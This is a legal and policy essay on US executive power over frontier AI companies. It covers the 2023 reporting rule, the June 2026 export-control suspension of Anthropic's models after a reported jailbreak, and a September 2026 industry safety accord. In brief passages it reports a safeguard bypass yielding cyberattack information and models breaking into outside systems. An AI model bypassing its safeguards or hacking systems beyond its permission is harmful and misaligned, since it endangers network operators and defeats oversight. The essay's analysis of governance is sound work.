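A president needs a statute to compel an AI company to do something, and Congress has not passed one for frontier models. Government lawyers therefore look for existing laws whose wording fits. Under Biden, they used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from companies that train very large models. Under Trump, they used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models.

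Congress passed both acts, so a directive that rests on one of them has better authorization than one that rests only on the president's election. But legislators who grant a power also decide what it is for, which officials may use it and what those officials must do first. Congress made these decisions in 1950 for the Korean War and in 2018 largely out of concern about technology going to China. The authorization cost of applying either statute to something those legislators did not have in view is that Congress has not voted on whether the power should extend that far. This cost may be small if the new use resembles earlier ones and requires little of anyone, but it may be large even if a court would uphold the use.

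### Reports on large training runs

In section 4.2 of his October 2023 order, Biden told the commerce secretary to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

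Until Commerce wrote a more exact test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No model known in October 2023 had passed the 10^26 threshold. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

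Biden cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, and Commerce later relied on section 705. That section lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine and up to a year in prison. The act's better-known powers let the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders and pay companies to expand production. The act was also one of the property laws that Truman did not follow in the steel case.

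Critics objected that Biden had used a production law to supervise producers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the trade group NetChoice made similar arguments. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The text of the act gave the critics some support. Section 705 lets the president collect only the information he needs to administer the rest of the act, which is about supplying the national defense. Biden was not trying to buy more frontier models or speed up their production, and a report on whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice provides little information about supply. Ongoing reports from a whole class of companies also look more like permanent regulation than a survey.

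Defenders could also point to the act's text. Congress had widened its definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce had surveyed industries under section 705 for decades. In 2011 the Obama administration used it to make telecommunications companies disclose foreign-made equipment in their networks, out of concern about Chinese spying. BIS argued in 2024 that the military was coming to depend on these models and that the government needed to know whether they were reliable and well protected. The burden was also light. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds, and those companies had to file reports but did not need permission to train or release anything.

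Defenders of the reporting requirement seem to have the better argument for asking who was training large models and how well they guarded them, since earlier surveys included similar questions. Their argument for requiring test results is weaker, unless a general interest in safe technology counts as national defense, in which case the act would apply to almost any industry. No court ruled on the matter. BIS published a proposed rule in September 2024 and took public comments for 30 days, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Congress did not vote on creating the reporting program or on ending it.

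Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act every few years, and defenders of a new use can sometimes argue that members approved it by renewing the law. Defenders of Biden's order could not argue this, because Congress had last renewed the act in 2018, for seven years, and the order was issued and revoked before the next renewal.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

The Trump administration used export law to demand far more of a company. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected partners. Fable 5 is the public version, with added safeguards to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks.

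Amazon's Andy Jassy reportedly raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, because Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Anthropic's model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model (Nolan, 2026) collects the press accounts of the episode. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, and a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. White House officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not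 heard about a national security threat before then.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or making it available to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own non-citizen employees without permanent residence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited export laws, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The shutdown became global within hours because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

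The government's account of the danger came mainly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who was still advising the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

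Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, because no developer can yet rule one out, but said that testers, including the US and British governments, had not found one in thousands of hours of testing before launch.

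Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view, according to Cyber Security News, though network defenders also had reason to want the models back. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, points out that Anthropic itself had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly in April. If that was right, and if users eventually break through every model's safeguards, a public version of its successor could be dangerous too. Officials could reasonably worry about that on June 12, but their worry doesn't settle whether Congress had given them the power to act on it in this way.

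### The provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. Both mention license requirements that officials impose by informing a particular person, so the form of the letter was lawful on its face. The conditions attached to each provision pose the difficulty.

Section 4817, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the president to run a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how a technology is developing abroad, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls the technologies identified through this process, and may start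 with interim controls, such as a letter to one company.

Under that wording, the secretary can use a letter to act quickly once the agencies have identified a technology, but not to replace the identification. Commerce's 2018 request for public comments on emerging technologies did not settle which of a long list of broad fields to control, though the government could argue that it named AI as a candidate. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. Trump's BIS rescinded the rule that May, saying it had stifled innovation.

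On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process before it acted and, if not, on what authority it had skipped that process. They also asked whether rival models, including ones anyone can download, had similar abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

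The regulation is a poor fit for a different reason, which is that it is much narrower than Lutnick's order. Under *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security may require a license where it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use". This roughly means helping to build, run or maintain military equipment for the intelligence arm of certain countries' armed forces. The regulation covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, plus a few countries under heavier US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, including those outside the regulation, such as Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, calls the citation odd and notes that Commerce never explained which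 military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

BIS could defend the order's breadth by citing its authority to act on the risk of "diversion", meaning that an item sold to a harmless customer ends up with a hostile one. Anyone with an internet connection can pose as a user in a friendly country, so a ban limited to a few countries might stop only the careless. That reasoning could support a worldwide license requirement for Mythos 5, but it would also support one for any capable software that people can use online, and Commerce had never read the regulation that way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce normally sends is-informed letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment about sales to particular customers, often in China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

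### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Even if the models were technology that Commerce could control, the department had power only over exports and a few related transactions. In everyday language, an export is something that leaves the country. Fable 5 never left. It ran on servers, and users sent it questions and received answers over the internet.

Export law defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does, which helps the government a little. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For instance, if an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the blueprints for a controlled machine, the law treats the blueprints as exported to China. A release occurs when the foreign national actually learns the technology,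 by inspecting it or being told about it.

Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights of Fable 5 probably do receive a release. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never see the weights, so a control on the weights would have applied only to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

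The Harvard essay gives several reasons to doubt that those users receive a release either. BIS said in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily understand, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

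That last exclusion matters because Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Access that lets a competitor copy much of a model might amount to releasing it. But a competitor can also reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS does not treat that possibility as a release.

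Rozenshtein suggests another route, based on the regulations' definition of "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps somebody build one might be controlled technology, and the user has certainly received it. This is a more natural reading, but it supports a narrower order than Lutnick's, which required a license for the models regardless of what anyone asked them. To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

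Five months earlier, on January 12, 2026, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would add remote access to the transactions that Commerce can license and penalize. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said more cautiously that the laws do not explicitly cover it (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where Latham & Watkins (2026) described it as awaiting action. On June 25, with Fable 5 still offline, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access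 Security Act*, 2026).

Judges are usually, and rightly, wary of treating a later bill as evidence of what an older law means. One chamber cannot change a statute by passing a bill that implies the statute needs amending, and members sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The House was also concerned mainly with Chinese companies that rent time on American chips in overseas data centers. Renting chips is different from asking a chatbot questions, although one member did give access to tools for offensive cyber operations as an example.

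The vote is stronger evidence about democratic authorization. Hundreds of representatives from both parties believed that they had not yet given the president this power and were willing to give it to him with conditions. The bill would require the commerce secretary to find that a use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their effect on the economy. In June the administration used much the same power without those conditions.

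### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the order and issue a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), the company claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on trade and finance in national emergencies, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA claim faced an extra obstacle because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that act.

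Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using that act to restrict trade in materials such as books, films and news. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this limit. But Congress wrote a similar one into section 4817, the provision Lutnick cited, by forbidding the secretary to use that section to control technology that the Berman Amendment describes. It is unclear whether an exception for books and films covers an AI model, but Legion could at least make the argument under the statute that Commerce had chosen.

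The judge never had to consider it, because Commerce ended the license requirement on June 30, a week after Legion sued. A partial exemption four days earlier had covered "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 began to return on July 1, and Legion then dropped its suit. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has decided that question, and Commerce could rely on the same reading of the law again.

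The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls add to the authorization cost. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. No statute requires an AI developer to agree on release procedures with the Commerce Department. The duties may be sensible, and Anthropic had publicly supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Officials instead obtained the company's agreement by imposing a restriction of doubtful legality and then offering to remove it. Removing the restriction also ended the case in which a judge might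 have ruled on it.

### The major questions doctrine

If a similar case reaches judgment, the company will probably invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this Supreme Court rule, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague or general words.

The Court developed the rule in cases about new uses of old statutes. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), it held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug fairly well. Congress had passed several narrower tobacco laws and had repeatedly declined to give the agency that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the first case in which a majority used the doctrine's name, the Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used section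 of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel about $430 billion of debt.

Biden's reporting requirement would probably have survived this test. It applied to a handful of companies and imposed little burden on them, and section 705 explicitly covers reports. A challenger would have had to show that the statute, on an ordinary reading, did not authorize the requirement.

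The June letter is more vulnerable under the major questions doctrine. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Commerce had never used section 4817(b)(1) against a commercial AI model, and members of Congress were considering a bill to grant the power it claimed, which counted against agencies in earlier cases. The government would answer that restricting two of one company's products for 18 days did not transform the economy. But according to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. If a judge took that statement seriously, the case would concern a licensing system for the whole frontier industry. Mark and Scher (2025) studied such systems in *Governing AI R&D* before the dispute began and concluded that the doctrine would require Congress to pass new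 legislation for them, although they favor government approval of dangerous models.

The major questions doctrine is meant to serve democracy by keeping important choices with the legislature. It also has a democratic drawback, because judges decide which questions are major without a precise test. When Congress is deadlocked, a ruling that only Congress may act can prevent any action at all.

### What *Learning Resources v. Trump* decided

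In 2025, Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Learning Resources, an educational toy company, was among those that sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

The government's case rested on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words did not authorize tariffs. He reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the act in almost fifty years. Roberts and two other justices, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that emergency statutes are exempt from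 it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to reach it. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, found it strange that a president could block imports entirely but not tax them. He also thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

The ruling limits AI directives less than its fame might suggest. IEEPA mentions exports as well as imports and expressly lets the president prohibit transactions, so a ban on sending model weights to China would avoid the problem that defeated the tariffs. Lutnick relied mainly on a different statute in any case, one that Congress plainly meant to let Commerce require licenses. The ruling also produced no majority for applying the major questions doctrine to emergency powers. Three justices said it applies, three did not need to decide, and three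 said it has no place in foreign affairs.

The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling makes it harder to argue that judges should read a security statute generously because the president has declared an emergency or invoked a foreign threat. Six justices, three appointed by Democrats and three by Republicans, declined to do that for the president's most important economic policy. Lawyers who wanted to use IEEPA as a second legal basis for an order like the June letter would have to explain how its words cover a chatbot's answers. According to the Harvard essay, this basis is even weaker than the export regulations, partly because of the Berman Amendment. The essay also gives a counterargument: the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, so the idea that the act covers online services is not new.

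### The case for reading old statutes broadly

The main reply to all these objections is that Congress often writes in general terms on purpose. Legislators know they cannot predict every danger, so they describe a kind of problem and leave officials to recognize new instances of it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, even though the Congress that wrote the definition was not thinking about global warming. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen broad words to keep the law from becoming obsolete. Justice Kagan made the same argument in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*. She argued that Congress delegates broadly so that agencies can respond to new and big problems, and that a court defeats this purpose when it demands specific permission for each one.

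This argument works well for the Export Control Reform Act, in one respect better than for the Clean Air Act. In section 4817, Congress legislated about technologies that were still emerging. The members who voted for it in 2018 were expressly providing for inventions they had not heard of, so nobody can fairly object that Fable 5 was unknown to them. A frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws is close to what they must have had in mind.

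But those members also specified how officials should decide which inventions to control. They required agencies to weigh the harm to American development and to hear from the public, and they protected informational materials. A president who relies on the section's breadth should show some respect for its conditions, since Congress passed both in the same vote. The argument is also stronger for new technologies than for new kinds of transactions, so it better supports classifying an AI model as an emerging technology than treating an answer to a question as an export.

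The Defense Production Act has fewer conditions of that sort, and its power to collect information is broad even by the standards of 1950. The reply to Biden's critics is simpler here, because Congress gave the president wide discretion to ask industry for information and Biden used it. The more a directive is limited to gathering information, the less it takes from Congress, because members can use what officials learn when they write a law.

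A generous reading of an old statute is easier to defend as legal cover for the first few days of an emergency than as the basis for a standing system of release approvals. If the government was right about the jailbreak, and hostile hackers could have used Fable 5 to break into hospitals that weekend, few people would have wanted Lutnick to wait for a comment period. Section 4817 provides for interim controls because delay can be dangerous. Rozenshtein found the legal authority for the June letter at least "facially plausible", but still concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if Washington meant to keep switching frontier models on and off.

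## Who is consulted before a directive is signed

Even a president with clear statutory authority has to choose what to order, and the demand for deliberation concerns who can influence that choice before it is made. Executive orders meet this demand better than their reputation suggests, at least inside the government, and better than the accord of September 2026 does.

### From draft to signature

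No statute sets a general procedure for preparing executive orders. Presidents mostly follow one that John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, in Executive Order 11030, and that later presidents amended. It works roughly like this:

1. An agency or the White House staff writes a draft. An agency sends its draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, with a letter on the order's purpose, background and relation to existing law.
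2. OMB circulates the draft to the agencies it would affect, which can object, propose new wording or ask for exemptions. This step owes more to custom than to Kennedy's rules.
3. If the budget director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, whose Office of Legal Counsel checks its form and legality.
4. The Office of the Federal Register checks the format and looks for typing errors.
5. The president signs, and the Federal Register publishes the order.

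If the budget director or the attorney general disapproves of a draft, staff may still take it to the president, but they must attach the reasons for the disapproval. The president can also skip this procedure, because it rests on an order that he could repeal. When Trump signed his first ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries in January 2017, the Department of Homeland Security had almost no advance notice, although its officers had to enforce the ban at airports that night.

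Kennedy's procedure covers only executive orders and proclamations. Security memoranda usually go through the National Security Council staff instead. A department letter follows whatever routine the department has, and an accord need not follow any set procedure.

More people normally take part in shaping a bill than a directive, including some who oppose it. A committee can hold public hearings, where the minority party usually chooses some of the witnesses. Its members then propose amendments and vote on them, and those who lose can attach their dissent to the committee's report. On the floor, the Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present force a recorded vote, and both chambers must pass identical text. Party leaders often bypass much of this process by writing a bill in private and allowing no amendments, but citizens can still find out how each member voted if the vote was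 recorded.

Even a failed bill can put the objections to it on the public record. When Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill on September 29, he had to object on the Senate floor. He complained about the power it gave to officials, called for a role for "independent judges", and said that any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, Roll Call reported. Warner now knows what he would have to offer Cruz, and voters in Texas can judge Cruz's reasons. An official who objects to a draft executive order normally does so in a memo that the public won't see for years, if ever.

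### What Rudalevige found in the archives

The main evidence that executive orders can be deliberative comes from *By Executive Order* (2021), by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige. Many scholars had treated an executive order as the clearest case of a president acting alone. Rudalevige tested this by reconstructing how officials had written the orders. He used budget office files, presidential libraries and interviews to examine more than 500 orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 that officials had negotiated but no president issued.

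He found that agencies had proposed the vast majority of the orders, and that bargaining across the executive branch had shaped them. Officials could delay, weaken or stop an order, as the unissued drafts suggest. Presidents tolerate this because agencies have knowledge the White House lacks and will have to carry out the order.

Agency review is a real form of deliberation. Agencies have their own experts, lawyers and legal duties, and they often disagree, so a draft that passes their review has faced some serious objections. They also bring in outside views indirectly. The Labor Department hears from unions, for instance, and the Commerce Department hears from exporters.

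But Rudalevige's study is about bargaining within the executive branch. Nearly everyone who took part worked for the president, and he could fire the most senior of them. Neither the opposition party nor the public had a right to be heard. Rudalevige had to go to the archives to learn who had objected to what, and by then it is too late for voters to act on the information. An average over hundreds of orders, many of them routine ones about matters such as pay scales and advisory boards, may not hold for the few that a president cares about most. The book came out in 2021, so it covers none of the frontier AI orders.

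The known details of how Trump's June 2026 order on AI security was drafted partly fit his account. Some participants wanted to make pre-release testing of models mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the former AI czar, instead got a voluntary scheme with a 30-day testing window, which was shorter than others had proposed, and agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models.

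That was bargaining, and it changed the policy. But Sacks had by then left his White House post and returned to his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He still had considerable influence, since the White House had abruptly canceled the signing of an earlier version in May after he became involved, though Trump was not keen on it either. Rudalevige described agencies arguing for programs they would have to run, whereas here an investor argued successfully for lighter rules on an industry in which his firm invests. The account also rests on a single unnamed source, because the process left no public record that could confirm or correct it.

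### Two requests for public comment

A president can ask the public first, and both Biden's and Trump's administrations have done so on AI. On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, OMB published draft guidance on how federal agencies may use AI and invited comments until December 5. The draft required agencies to take precautions, such as testing a system before use, wherever AI affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using any system for which they had not done so by August 1, 2024. OMB issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024, and moved that deadline to December 1.

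The White House chose the timing and form of this consultation, but Congress had already told OMB to write such guidance with public input, in the AI in Government Act of 2020. The act gave OMB 180 days to publish a draft for public comment, so the consultation began more than two years late. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) recounts that OMB had still produced nothing by late 2022, when Congress passed a second act that essentially repeated the instruction. (Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to the memorandum.)

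Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025, apparently without publishing a draft first. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how little changed. The new memorandum gave less weight to bias and equity but kept most of the structure, including the rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum standards. Friedler and Selbst's explanation is that a government cannot function without instructions of this kind, so the continuity may not show that guidance lasts longer when the public has helped to write it.

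Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, argue that private firms hold most of the technical expertise, but that workers, users and people affected by AI also have information regulators need. A veteran whom an algorithm has wrongly scored as low-risk can tell officials something its engineers may have missed. Mulligan served in the Biden White House, and the article is partly a defense of its methods. Their argument is strongest for AI in benefits offices and hospitals, which was OMB's subject. It is weaker for deciding how to test whether a frontier model can break into a power grid, though outsiders can still say how much risk they would accept and for what benefit.

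The second Trump administration held a larger consultation. Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI leadership gave his staff 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. On February 6 the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. It had received about 10,000 responses by the March 15 deadline, and later published them. They came from AI companies, trade groups, universities and many individuals, including writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work. The White House released the plan on July 23.

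Some of the plan resembles what companies had requested. OpenAI had asked for federal law to override state AI laws, and under the plan agencies were to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. Anthropic had asked for more government testing of models for national security risks, and the plan assigned that work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. The plan did not address copyright, the issue that mattered most to the writers and artists, but Trump said in his speech at the launch that a company could not be expected to pay for every article its model learned from.

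The administration may have agreed with OpenAI from the start, so these matches don't prove that the companies wrote the policy. Vice President JD Vance had already attacked excessive AI regulation in a speech in Paris on February 11, a month before the deadline for comments. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether the comments influenced the plan, because no official had to explain which ones changed it.

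An agency that makes a rule by notice and comment must answer the significant objections. Without that duty, officials can publish 10,000 public comments and never address the best argument against what they already planned to do. People whose objections are rejected don't learn whether officials thought the argument was wrong, thought something else outweighed it, or didn't read it. Commenters are self-selected and not a fair sample of Americans, so counting their comments would be a poor way to make policy. But a good objection deserves an answer even if only one person raises it, so the duty to reply matters more than the number of comments received.

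### Drafting the September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House also released as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", had no such public stage. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it while sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text. All the sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

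Trump, Johnson and the executives met for lunch at the White House on September 29. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the list of people who had accepted invitations and published it in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*. Apart from Trump, the list includes 19 executives and investors, ten members of his administration, and one legislator, Johnson. It includes no Democrats, state officials, independent scientists, union leaders or consumer advocates.

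Six of the companies signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), so the accord has a sizable gap even as an industry agreement.

The text runs to fewer than 400 words and was evidently written fast. Under Trump's signature it reads "Unites States", a slip that the Federal Register's proofreaders would probably have caught in an executive order. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the terms. The signers promised "four layers of controls and audits", to which the companies and the administration's AI task force attached dates on December 3:

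| Layer | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
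| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The scheme resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But in accounting, outside bodies set the standards, a federal board inspects the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the accord, each company sets its own standards and picks its own evaluator, who reports to the company's directors. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so they will lead the revision of the standards as well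 as the drafting.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way", because "the biggest people in the world" had signed it and he had signed it as president, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Sacks called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference where 44 countries planned the postwar monetary system.

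Both remarks were partly salesmanship, but the comparisons are useful. The men who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 also met behind closed doors and were not a cross-section of the public, but they then published their draft, and elected state conventions debated it for months before ratifying it. The Bretton Woods negotiators also needed approval at home, and Congress passed a law in July 1945 to let the United States join the new institutions. Private drafting is easier to forgive when a public body can later reject the draft, but nobody outside the lunch could reject the accord.

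### The task force

On the day of the lunch, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By mid-October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was chairing a task force of government officials. This was an improvement because Congress can call officials to testify about their work.

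The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It began by commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, Gold reported. The council will evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. A 1972 law generally requires such councils to meet in public and have a balanced membership, so outsiders may see more of this report than they saw of the accord.

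The December dates, by contrast, came from another meeting between the companies and the administration. The dates made vague promises more definite. On January 1, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company names one. As with the accord, the public learned the terms after the participants had settled them.

### Speed and expertise

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed. Zuckerberg and the White House went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, in a month when AI companies were admitting that their models had broken into outside systems and the Senate's own talks had stalled. Many companies already had some of the four layers, but a public promise by six rivals makes it harder for any one of them to drop a safeguard to save money.

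They can also argue that the companies know the subject best. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because of their complexity. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more careful. He did not think one meeting would solve AI regulation, but he saw value in convening the industry to find out what rules it could operate within, as a starting point for legislatures. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

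Expertise is a good reason to include the companies, but it doesn't explain why everyone else was left out. Academic researchers and independent evaluators also understand frontier models, and the government employs its own testers at CAISI. Some of them might have asked for audits that the public can read. The companies also had a financial interest in the terms. Brian Schatz asked the Senate that day whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Trump said "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked him why the public should trust them to do so.

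Warner's bill included two duties that the drafters left out of the four layers. Developers would have had to give a federal board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Both duties would have given the government information that the companies can now withhold. Leaving them out does not prove that the executives were protecting themselves, since voluntary promises are bound to be less demanding than a statute.

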